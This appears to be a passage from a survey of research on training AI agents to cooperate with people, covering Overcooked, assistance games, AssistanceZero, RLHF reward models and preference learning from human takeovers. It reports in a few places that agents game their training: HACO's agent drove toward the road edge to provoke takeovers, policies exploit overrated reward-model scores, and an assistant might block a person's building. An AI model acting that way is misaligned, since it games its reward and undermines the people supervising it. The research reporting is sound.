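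The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They used behavioural cloning to train a simulated human on each half, one to be a training partner and the other for testing. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to score well with the training partner. In most kitchens, the agent began in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the training partner, because agents that started with a competent partner often let the partner do all the work.

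Agents trained by self-play scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with a simulated human reserved for testing, they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. An agent trained with another simulated human did much better on this test.

The effect was smaller with real people. Sixty participants each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained on human data scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it beat self-play (p = 0.01) and agents that had practised in a small group (p < 0.01). These results exclude 41 games that were broken or in which the participant wasn't trying, often because they were getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the lead over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

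People may have narrowed the gap by adapting to the self-play agents. In the ring-shaped kitchen, these agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with their partner until the person gave way. In the cramped kitchen, they carried soup along the same route even when someone was blocking it, and participants learned to stand elsewhere. The simulated human couldn't adapt like this, so the simulations made self-play look worse than it was with real people.

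Human data may have helped only because it made training more varied, and not because the cloned human resembled people. A cloned human acts more erratically than a trained agent, so its partner experiences a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

### Varied partners instead of human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) applied the idea of variety in a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play. Each started from different random settings, so the agents could arrive at different conventions. The researchers kept three versions of each agent: untrained, half as good as it would become, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to score well with partners drawn at random from these 96 versions of varying skill. The partners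 no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

At the one-lane bridge, such a pool would contain cars that always wait, cars that always go, and beginners that stop halfway. An agent that has to get across with each of them learns to watch what the other car does before deciding whether to go.

In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games of *Overcooked* with a changing set of agents and earned a bonus of 10 cents per dish. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 3.4 dishes per game across all partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more dishes than teams with an agent trained on human data, a self-play agent or an agent from a group that had trained together (p < 0.001 for each). The agent trained on human data again beat self-play. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the one trained on human data,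 though this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

The less skilled partners in the pool were essential. When Strouse and colleagues trained with only the finished versions, average deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. These games were longer than the ones people played. Real participants spent much of their time standing still, which a fully trained partner rarely does, so an agent trained only with skilled partners was badly prepared for them. Increasing the number of original agents from 32 to 128 helped less, raising deliveries only from 10.6 to 10.8.

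The comparison put human data at a disadvantage, however. The rival agent trained with a single simulated human, which had learned from half of a set of just 25 recorded games. That set had about a third as many games per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues had. The study shows that training with varied partners can work better than training with one simulated human built from a small dataset, but not that recordings of people are useless. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human data.

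Fictitious Co-Play also assumes that the score captures what the person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. The person dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. The agent has trained only with partners that pursued the highest score, which came from onion soup. It therefore adds onions to a pot that already contains tomatoes, and the mixed soup is worth nothing. To avoid this, the pool of training partners would have to include some with human preferences, even preferences that lower the score, so someone would have to know or guess what those preferences are.

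### Tests with people since then

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested its method, CoMeDi, with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. CoMeDi was the only agent there to beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The result needs repeating because the sample was small and the p-value was close to the usual limit of 0.05.

Later work mostly looks for better ways to vary the partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains agents with partners that play imperfectly in many different ways. The method also worked with 40 people, but agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, partly because some participants had little experience of the game.

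Agents still tend to stick to one part of the task. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with programs that do only part of the work. When one program served soup but never fetched an onion, the agent trained with PopGen's varied partners put about five onions in the pot per game, and the self-play agent put in none. When another program filled the pot but never started the cooking, the self-play agent picked up a dish 22 times per game and never got any soup. Fictitious Co-Play agents also stuck to serving.

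Most tests with people are short. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), each of 73 participants played a single game of 200 steps with each of six agents. This measures how well an agent works with a stranger, but leaves little time for the two to get used to each other. Over repeated games in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people steadily improved as they worked out a shared strategy, while teams of a person and an agent stayed at the same level. The people paired with agents took over more of the deliveries, but this didn't change the score.

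In *Overcooked*, recordings of people no longer seem necessary for training a good partner, because the score defines what both players want and a varied pool of training partners covers many ways of achieving it. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses self-play and other ways of varying partners for its main simulated comparisons, and doesn't include an agent trained with cloned humans among them. Researchers still use recordings to build simulated humans for testing. The best recent evidence that human data also helps in training comes from a Minecraft task in which the agent doesn't know what the person is trying to build.

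### Learning with a live partner

In all these experiments, the agent had finished learning before it worked with a person. In *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (2019), Tjomsland, Shafti and Faisal instead let a robot learn with a human partner from the beginning. A robot arm holds a tray with a ball, a barrier with a gap in it and a goal in one corner. The person controls the tray's tilt in one direction by tilting a smaller tray by hand, and the agent controls the tilt in the other, so neither can steer the ball to the goal alone.

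The agent chose a new movement every 0.2 seconds. It lost a point for each step and gained 10 when the ball reached the goal, so it couldn't learn where the goal was until the pair had got there at least once. Ten people each trained an agent for about 30 minutes, including 10 minutes (3,000 steps) of actual play. Each person then played ten test rounds with their agent and ten with a human expert. Five did about as well with the agent as with the expert, and the other five did worse with the agent. The successful five had all reached the goal more than twice in the first 500 steps, while the others had reached it at most once.

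"About as well" here means that there was no significant difference over ten rounds of each kind, which is weak evidence that the agent was as good as the expert. The scores also combine the agent's skill with the person's. In a separate run with one participant, the pair reached the goal in the first test, when the agent was still moving at random. Tjomsland and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the agent and how much from the person adapting to it.

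The follow-up, *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues, 2020), looked more closely at how partners adapt to each other. Seven new players started with the same partly trained agent and played 80 trials of up to 40 seconds. After each trial, the agent learned from a replay buffer of only the last five trials. A short buffer suits a partner who is also learning, because older steps record how the person played before they improved. On average, the pairs reached the goal increasingly often, with progress starting to level off by the end.

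The researchers then stopped the agents from learning and had every player do ten trials with each of several agents, without saying which was which. Each player started and finished with their own agent. In between, they worked with an agent trained by the expert and three agents from the earlier participants, S1, S5 and S7.

Three players did consistently well with their own agents, two did moderately well and two did badly. The three best players did much worse with the agent from S1, but three of the weaker players did better with it than with their own. One of those three matched the highest scores in the study when paired with the agent from S7. Some agents therefore suit some people better than others, and a player's low score with their own agent doesn't necessarily mean they lack skill.

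Shafti and colleagues compared the agents without people by giving them all the same set of more than a million situations and calculating how closely their actions agreed. In general, players did better with agents that behaved more like their own. This fits the idea that an agent comes to reflect the person who trained it, but with seven players and no reported test of the trend, the evidence is only suggestive. The players could also keep learning during the test, which lasted up to 60 trials, although the agents no longer could.

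Training an agent with one person doesn't guarantee that it will be a good partner for that person. The agents that did badly had changed their behaviour mostly around the barrier, where the initial agent was already competent, and less near the goal, where its movements were too coarse. A person and an agent who learn together can get stuck in a bad way of working, and changing partners might be the quickest way to fix it.

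### When only the person knows the goal

The cooks and the ball players all know what counts as success. Someone who asks for help with a meal or a house often has a goal that the helper has to work out. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game, now usually called an assistance game. It consists of

$$M = \langle S,\ \{A^H, A^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle$$

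$S$ is the set of situations, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next situation after both have acted. $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals, and only the human knows which one, $\theta$, is the real goal. $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the initial situation and goal, which both players know, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Human and robot receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, and the best pair of policies maximizes

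$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

The robot's reward depends on a goal it doesn't know, so it can earn more by learning about the goal before acting. Suppose a robot can make tea or coffee for someone, and it thinks the person is equally likely to want either. The right drink earns a reward of 10 and the wrong one earns nothing, so acting at once earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average. If the robot waits one step, it takes a penalty of 1 but sees the person reach for a teacup or a coffee mug. It then makes the right drink, for a total of 10 − 1 = 9. Asking would earn just as much if it carried the same penalty and the person answered truthfully.

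The robot doesn't always wait. If it is already 95% sure that the person wants tea, making tea at once yields 9.5, which is better than 9. Waiting is also less useful if the person's movements are hard to read. When the cup they reach for indicates the right drink only 60% of the time, waiting yields 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, the same as guessing. This behavior follows from maximizing expected reward while uncertain about the person's goal, so the designer doesn't have to program it as a separate rule.

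The game also gives the person a reason to teach. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to infer a reward from behaviour, assumes that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show that people who act this way can communicate their preferences poorly. A person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$.

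Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to them, and one of each is worth 1.00. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ lies somewhere between 0 and 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the items they make themselves but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

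An experienced teacher may deliberately demonstrate something other than the best way to do a task. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen goals, a robot learned more from demonstrations that a program had designed to be informative than from expert demonstrations. Both teacher and learner were programs, so the result doesn't show that people teach this way.

### Building houses in Minecraft

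For years, researchers solved only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger one, in which a person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, and only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain a point when either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake.

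When trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The blocks it placed early in training were usually wrong, so it learned to stop placing them. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building. With the best version of PPO, the assistant built 7% of the house.

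AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess through self-play and chooses moves by simulating what might follow. In those games the rules determine the result of each move. Here the result depends on which house the person wants, which the assistant doesn't know, and on the person's next action, so the neural network also learns to predict both. For every position on the site, it estimates the probability of each type of block. If it estimates a 70% probability that a plank belongs in a certain place, putting one there has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4. At 40% the expected reward is −0.2, so it is better for the assistant to wait or work elsewhere until the person's building makes the plan clearer. With the same simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions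 from 200 to 158.

Training takes far more practice than a real person could provide, so the assistant needed a simulated builder to practice with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. They used these recordings to compare several kinds of simulated builder. The table shows each simulated builder's error in predicting the actions of people building alone, and how much of a house it built alone in ten minutes.

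| Simulated builder | What it is based on | Prediction error | House built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward only | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | Reward only | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | Recordings only | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | Recordings and search for reward | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | | 80% |

Builders trained only on the reward were too fast and did things people don't do. The clone predicted individual actions best, but its errors accumulated and it fell behind. The combined method, piKL, came close to people on both measures and generally produced the best assistants. Human data helped here, even though there was very little of it.

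Sixteen people then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human, in random order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. AssistanceZero impressed participants by removing the other misplaced blocks after they had removed one or two.

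The imitation-trained assistant was a weak baseline. It first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions from 10,000 generated sessions, but it learned how to assist from only nine sessions with an experienced helper. The result shows that an assistance game of this size can produce a useful helper, but it is weaker evidence of how much better that helper is than an alternative trained on more examples of assisting.

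### Can the approach work outside a game?

One objection to assistance games is that they are too hard to solve. When two players each have private information, finding their best joint plan can take impractically long, even in fairly small problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier than this, since the goal is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. A game can be rewritten as a problem for a single decision-maker who is uncertain about the goal, and the robot only needs to track how probable each goal is. But when the goal could be any of $10^{400}$ houses, there are too many to track the probability of each one separately.

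AssistanceZero avoids the list by predicting each position separately. Each of the site's 1,100 positions can hold one of ten block types, including air, so the network outputs 11,000 probabilities. This approximation worked in this task, but it doesn't guarantee the best possible policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers guarantees for a different version of the problem, in which the human and assistant interact repeatedly and both learn. Its algorithms run efficiently, but the guarantee compares their total reward with only a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. If that pair would have earned 1,000 and $\alpha$ were 0.8, the algorithms' reward would be compared with 800.

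A harder objection to answer is that the assistant has to know how people behave. In the kitchen example, a robot built to assume that people always reach for the wrong cup will confidently make the wrong drink. Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem in *Overcooked*, where a planning program did well with an exact model of its simulated partner but got stuck in loops with an inaccurate one. Laidlaw and colleagues combined a few recordings with search to get a model good enough to train an assistant that helped real people. But they tested it in only one game with 16 participants, and people asking for help with their work or health are much harder to predict than people copying a blueprint.

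People also change their behaviour to suit the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the person's best action generally depends on what the robot currently believes. For example, someone who thinks the robot has misunderstood will make their next move more obvious. Laidlaw and colleagues' formal model leaves this out by assuming that the person's action depends only on the situation and the goal. They cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in support, but that 2016 result lets the person's policy depend on the robot's beliefs as well. In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated builders remember earlier events, so they can react to the assistant to some extent, but they don't learn over time as the ball-and-tray players did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their own solution has a related limitation, because it assumes that someone can give both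 players their policies in advance, which isn't possible with a person.

Finally, an assistant often serves several people who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the impossibility theorems of voting theory then apply, and that people may have a reason to mislead the robot. If two flatmates share a robot that averages their wishes about the heating, the one who wants 20 degrees can get closer to it by acting as if they wanted 25. The paper studies a game in which people first have to make choices for themselves, and the robot learns from those choices. To exaggerate convincingly, the flatmate would then have to sit in a room at 25 degrees. The researchers examine how far such drawbacks reduce the incentive to mislead.

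## How do these methods relate to reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Most of the methods described so far are RLHF in the broad sense of reinforcement learning that uses signals from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiments with TAMER and COACH in nearly the same words. HACO, PVP, RLIF and HIL-SERL count as well. HG-DAgger and IWR don't, because they only imitate the person and never estimate a reward or a value.

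*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses RLHF in the narrow sense of training a policy against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. In this sense, RLHF is one method alongside the others. TAMER is the most similar to it, but maximizes immediate predicted approval instead of the total over time.

### From comparisons to a policy

The narrow recipe starts with people who watch two recordings of the agent and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, then learns scores that explain their choices. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which is the two-option case of the formula that Jeon and colleagues apply to all kinds of feedback. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two recordings, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

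$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 73%, as in the earlier example of a passenger who compares two drives. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to another score. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

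Training fits the reward model by reducing the error $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, summed over all the comparisons. Suppose a passenger prefers a smooth drive to a fast one, but the model currently scores the smooth drive 0 and the fast one 1. The model gives the passenger's choice a probability of only 27%, so the error is 1.31. Training raises the smooth drive's score and lowers the fast one's, with adjustments proportional to 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. Once the smooth drive is ahead by 1, the error is 0.31 and the adjustments are proportional to 0.27. Other smooth drives also get higher scores, including ones nobody has compared, because the network generalises from their shared features.

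The policy then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores in place of a programmed reward. If the policy starts from a pretrained model, researchers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from it. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \,\Big]$$

where $y$ is an attempt, such as a chatbot's reply, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy produces it, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability under the starting model. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

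Suppose the starting model gives one reply 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rarer reply scores 1 point higher. With $\lambda = 1$, the best policy gives the rarer reply 23% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it does so 94% of the time. The penalty helps because the reward model learned only from the kinds of attempts that people compared, so its scores are less reliable for very different ones.

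### Backflips, Atari games and chatbots

Christiano and colleagues applied an early version of this recipe to eight simulated-robot tasks and seven Atari games. The agents had no access to the real reward or the game's score. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task, then compared clips of one to two seconds, usually spending three to five seconds on each comparison. They made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours.

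On the robot tasks, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. The games were harder, and results varied. In the racing game Enduro, an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it learns little from the score. The contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained outperformed one trained on the real score with the same algorithm. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. These results are only a rough guide to what human feedback can do, because each comes from a single run, and one of the researchers made the comparisons for two of the robot tasks.

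The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. Writing a reward for a backflip seems hard, and nobody could have demonstrated a backflip by controlling the robot's joints.

Some of their design choices address problems that also arise in takeovers. People sometimes press the wrong key, so the reward model includes a 10% chance that an answer is random. The system also trains several reward models and shows people pairs of clips on which the models disagree, much as EnsembleDAgger uses disagreement to decide when a person should take over. In some tasks, though, choosing pairs this way worked less well than choosing them at random.

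The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected all of them at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had been trained only on a beginner's play and had captured only part of what makes play good. This is distribution shift again, but it affects the reward model instead of the agent. As in DAgger, the remedy is to keep collecting labels as the agent's behaviour changes.

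OpenAI later adapted the method to language models, first to continue and summarise text, and then to follow instructions with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The policy is a pretrained language model that has learned to imitate replies written by people. People rank several of its replies to the same request, and the reward model gives each whole reply one score. The penalty for drifting from the starting model helps preserve its ability to write fluent text. The robots and game players of 2017 started from random behaviour, so they had no existing skill to preserve.

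### Comparisons or takeovers?

| | RLHF | Learning from takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| When the person acts | After the attempt, at any convenient time | During the attempt |
| What the person judges | Which of two attempts is better | Whether the agent's present course is acceptable |
| Can the person prevent harm? | Not in the attempts they compare | Yes, if they react in time |
| Skill needed | Recognising the better attempt | Fast reactions, and for most methods the ability to do the task |
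| Use without the person | The reward model can score any number of new attempts, but less accurately as behaviour changes | The learner can replay old corrections, but new behaviour needs a supervisor or a learned substitute |
| How it fails | The policy finds attempts that the reward model overrates | The agent copies poor corrections, or learns to provoke takeovers |

Comparisons have a clear advantage when people can judge how well a task is done but can't do it themselves. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) adds that when a simulated body has many joints and an unfamiliar shape, people also find it hard to tell whether a single movement was good, so comparing several longer stretches of behaviour is more natural.

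The other advantage is scale. Christiano and colleagues trained an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars using about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, or roughly 3,000 frames per comparison. A supervisor responsible for taking over from the agent would have had to watch all 4 million frames.

However, people compare an agent's behaviors after it has acted, which is too late to prevent a crash. This delay matters on a real road, but it is harmless in a simulator or when a language model writes a bad draft that nobody uses.

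Training against a reward model also tends to exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose a thousand attempts are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5. The top-scoring attempt will score about 1.6 points above average. The model predicts that people would prefer it to an average attempt 83% of the time, although they would actually have no preference. A policy that searches through millions of attempts for the highest score will therefore favour overrated ones. The drift penalty limits how far this can go, and new comparisons can correct the errors that people notice.

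Agents can still exploit takeovers. HACO's agent drove toward the edge of the road to get the human, a better driver, to take over, but the supervisor was present and could see it happening. The choice between the two methods depends mainly on how much harm a mistake could do during training and whether anyone can do the task. Comparisons are the better choice for backflips in a simulator. On a real road, an untrained agent needs someone who can take the wheel, even if comparisons later help refine how it drives.

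### Learning the reward first, or while helping

RLHF trains a reward model to estimate what people want and a policy to maximize that estimate. In an assistance game, the agent acts alongside a person whose goal it doesn't know, so a single policy both learns the goal and pursues it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) argues that separating learning from acting prevents some useful behaviour, because an agent that does both together can plan its actions based on what it expects to learn.

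Suppose a robot has to make someone a hot drink. The right drink is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth nothing, and each minute of delay subtracts 1. Boiling the water takes three minutes, and making the drink takes one more. The person is on the phone for the next three minutes and can then say whether they want tea or coffee. If the robot guesses now, it scores 5 − 4 = 1 on average. If it waits for the answer before starting work, it takes seven minutes and scores 3. But if it boils the water while it waits, it takes four minutes and scores 6. To see that boiling the water is worthwhile, the robot has to take into account that it will soon learn which drink the person wants.

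A policy trained with RLHF treats the reward model's score as the goal, so it has no incentive to keep its options open or ask the person questions. In Christiano and colleagues' system, people did compare pairs of behaviors that the system was unsure about, but a procedure separate from the policy chose those pairs. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of an assistance game, one in which the person can only state preferences.

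Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF for training helpful assistants. Their Minecraft experiment doesn't settle whether assistance games work better than RLHF, because its imitation-trained assistant wasn't trained further against a reward model fitted to preference comparisons.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) used simulated people who were still learning what they liked to test how much harm a wrong model of the person can do. A robot with the correct model of how they learned improved outcomes for most of them. A robot that assumed they already knew what they wanted, and that they chose it except for occasional mistakes, could do worse than no assistance.

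*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong estimate of a person's reward can lead an assistant to do serious harm. Instead of estimating the reward, its assistant tries to increase the person's influence over what happens next, for example by clearing a path without knowing where they want to go. But having more options isn't the same as getting what one wants, and an assistant that knew the goal could often do more.

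RLHF depends on a model of people too, because the Bradley-Terry formula assumes they usually pick the option with the higher score. This assumes much less than a full model of how someone will act over a whole task, which is one reason RLHF has been easier to apply to large problems.

### Turning takeovers into preferences

Every takeover provides a comparison between the agent's action and the person's, and newer methods extract preferences from these takeovers as they happen. Earlier work combined human actions with preferences more simply. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Ibarz and colleagues extended the 2017 method by adding human demonstrations and assuming that people always prefer these to the agent's own attempts.

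A good supervisor steps in early and keeps the car away from danger, so the data contain few examples of what to do when danger is close. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), the method of Cai and colleagues, also addresses this shortage by adding examples from predicted situations.

Once a second (every ten steps), a program predicts where the car would go if it repeated its proposed action ten times. The person sees this path on the screen as a row of dots. If it leads to a crash, they take over for the next ten steps. PPL pairs the person's action, $a_h$, with the agent's rejected action, $a_n$. It assumes that the person would also prefer $a_h$ to $a_n$ in each of the first $L$ predicted situations, $\tilde s_1$ to $\tilde s_L$, and stores the pair with each of them.

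Suppose the car is heading for a traffic cone. The agent proposes to go straight, and the person steers left. With $L = 4$, PPL adds four preferences for steering left over going straight, each from a position closer to the cone. The person's steering kept the car from reaching any of these positions.

The policy learns from these pairs by reducing the error

$$J^{pref} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s_i) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde s_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

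This is the Bradley-Terry error again, but an action's score is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability under the policy. PPL therefore needs no separate reward model. The error falls as the person's action becomes more likely under the policy relative to the rejected one.

If $\beta$ were 1 and the policy were four times as likely to go straight as to steer left, the formula would give the person's choice, steering left, a probability of 20%. Reversing the odds would raise this to 80%. Cai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the formula much less sensitive to these odds. Even odds of four to one in favour of steering left give only 53%, so training keeps making the policy more likely to steer left relative to going straight.

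A second error, $-\log \pi(a_h \mid s)$, trains the policy to imitate the person in the situations where they actually drove. It keeps the policy close to human driving, and PPL fails without it.

PPL's error on preferences resembles that of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train language models on comparisons without a reward model. DPO scores an attempt by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, which comes from rearranging the formula for the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$. PPL drops $\pi_0$ from the score, so it doesn't need a starting policy. In a test with a simulated expert, a version using DPO worked equally well but needed a starting policy cloned from 10,000 steps of expert driving.

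The choice of $L$ involves a trade-off. Steering slightly left may be right when the cone is some way off and far too little when it is directly ahead. Cai and colleagues express this as a limit on how far the agent falls short of the person:

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) = O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{pref}} + \delta_{dist}\big)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi_h$ and $\pi_n$ are the person's and the agent's policies, and $\epsilon$ is the error left after training. A larger $L$ covers more of the situations the agent would encounter, which reduces the mismatch $\delta_{dist}$. But it also makes more of the assumed preferences wrong, which increases $\delta_{pref}$. In the driving task, success rose as $L$ increased from 2 to 4 and eventually fell at longer horizons.

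The table shows results with a real person supervising in the MetaDrive simulator. Each method had 10,000 training steps, and the agents then drove alone on new roads.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |

PPL trained in 12 minutes. The table shows that PPL learns faster than the other methods, but not that it performs better in the end, because PVP reached 86% after 40,000 steps in its own paper.

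Further tests with a simulated expert show that much of the gain comes from the preferences. The full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% for only imitating the expert's driving. When the agent imitated the expert's action in the predicted situations but didn't learn to avoid the rejected action, it succeeded only 36% of the time. The assumed action is often not quite right for those situations, so it seems more useful as the better of two options than as something to copy exactly.

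PPL still needs someone who watches throughout and drives well, and Cai and colleagues assume that the person's correction is always the best one. They tested it only in simulation, where predicting the car's path was easy, though a simple formula for the car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary worked almost as well as the simulator (78% compared with 81%).

### Preferences on real robots

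Robots that receive a reward for success can use preferences as an additional guide. In OHP-RL, the method that Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, tested on a real robot arm, training moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. A learned weight determines how strongly it does this in each situation. After a takeover, the target for the weight is

$$\sigma\big(Q(s,a_h) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

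where $a$ is what the current policy would do. If the person's action has a value of 0.8 and the policy's has 0.3, the target is 0.62. If the policy improves until its action is worth 0.9, the target falls to 0.48. The weight also learns to stay near zero in situations where the robot acted without help.

The table gives the robots' success rates on three tasks they did alone after training. SiLRI, the method from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, combines imitation with reinforcement learning. The PVP results are for a version that Mo and colleagues adapted to tasks with a success reward.

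| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | Adapted PVP | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 32% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 34% | 66% | 68% |

OHP-RL had a clear lead only with the ball, but its success fell less in the sandbag task when operators moved the arm to a safe place instead of back towards a good path. SiLRI's success fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. A preference requires only that the person's action be better than the robot's, so rough corrections damage OHP-RL less than they damage a method that imitates them.

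The evidence for the formula behind the weight is weaker. A success is worth at most 1, so if the values are accurate, the target can vary only between about 0.27 and 0.73. With a constant target of 0.5, the robot still pressed the bell with 100% success, though it took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. When it learned from the preferences alone, without the reward for success, it succeeded only 34% of the time.

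*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses preferences to correct the robot's value estimates. Its method, PACT, addresses the problem that the robot's mistakes get credit when a person rescues it. HIL-SERL's operators had to keep takeovers short to avoid this problem.

PACT first locates the robot's mistakes by finding a stretch before the takeover in which progress on the task fell. It estimates progress with a small network trained on 20 demonstrations. It then compares the estimated values of the robot's rejected action and the person's action at the moment of the takeover. If the rejected action has a value of 0.7 and the person's has 0.5, PACT subtracts up to that difference of 0.2 from the value targets in the bad stretch, with the largest reductions near its end. It also trains the policy directly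 towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

In five tasks on a real robot arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58% for HIL-SERL. Humans controlled the arm for 32% of training steps with PACT and 47% with HIL-SERL, and average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. The largest gain was in an assembly task, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%.

These tests mainly compared PACT with HIL-SERL, so they don't show whether PACT is better than OHP-RL or other recent methods. PACT's correction to the values also subtracts nothing when the person's action already has a higher estimated value than the robot's, even if the values of the earlier mistakes are far too high.

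## How are language-model agents trained through their work with people?

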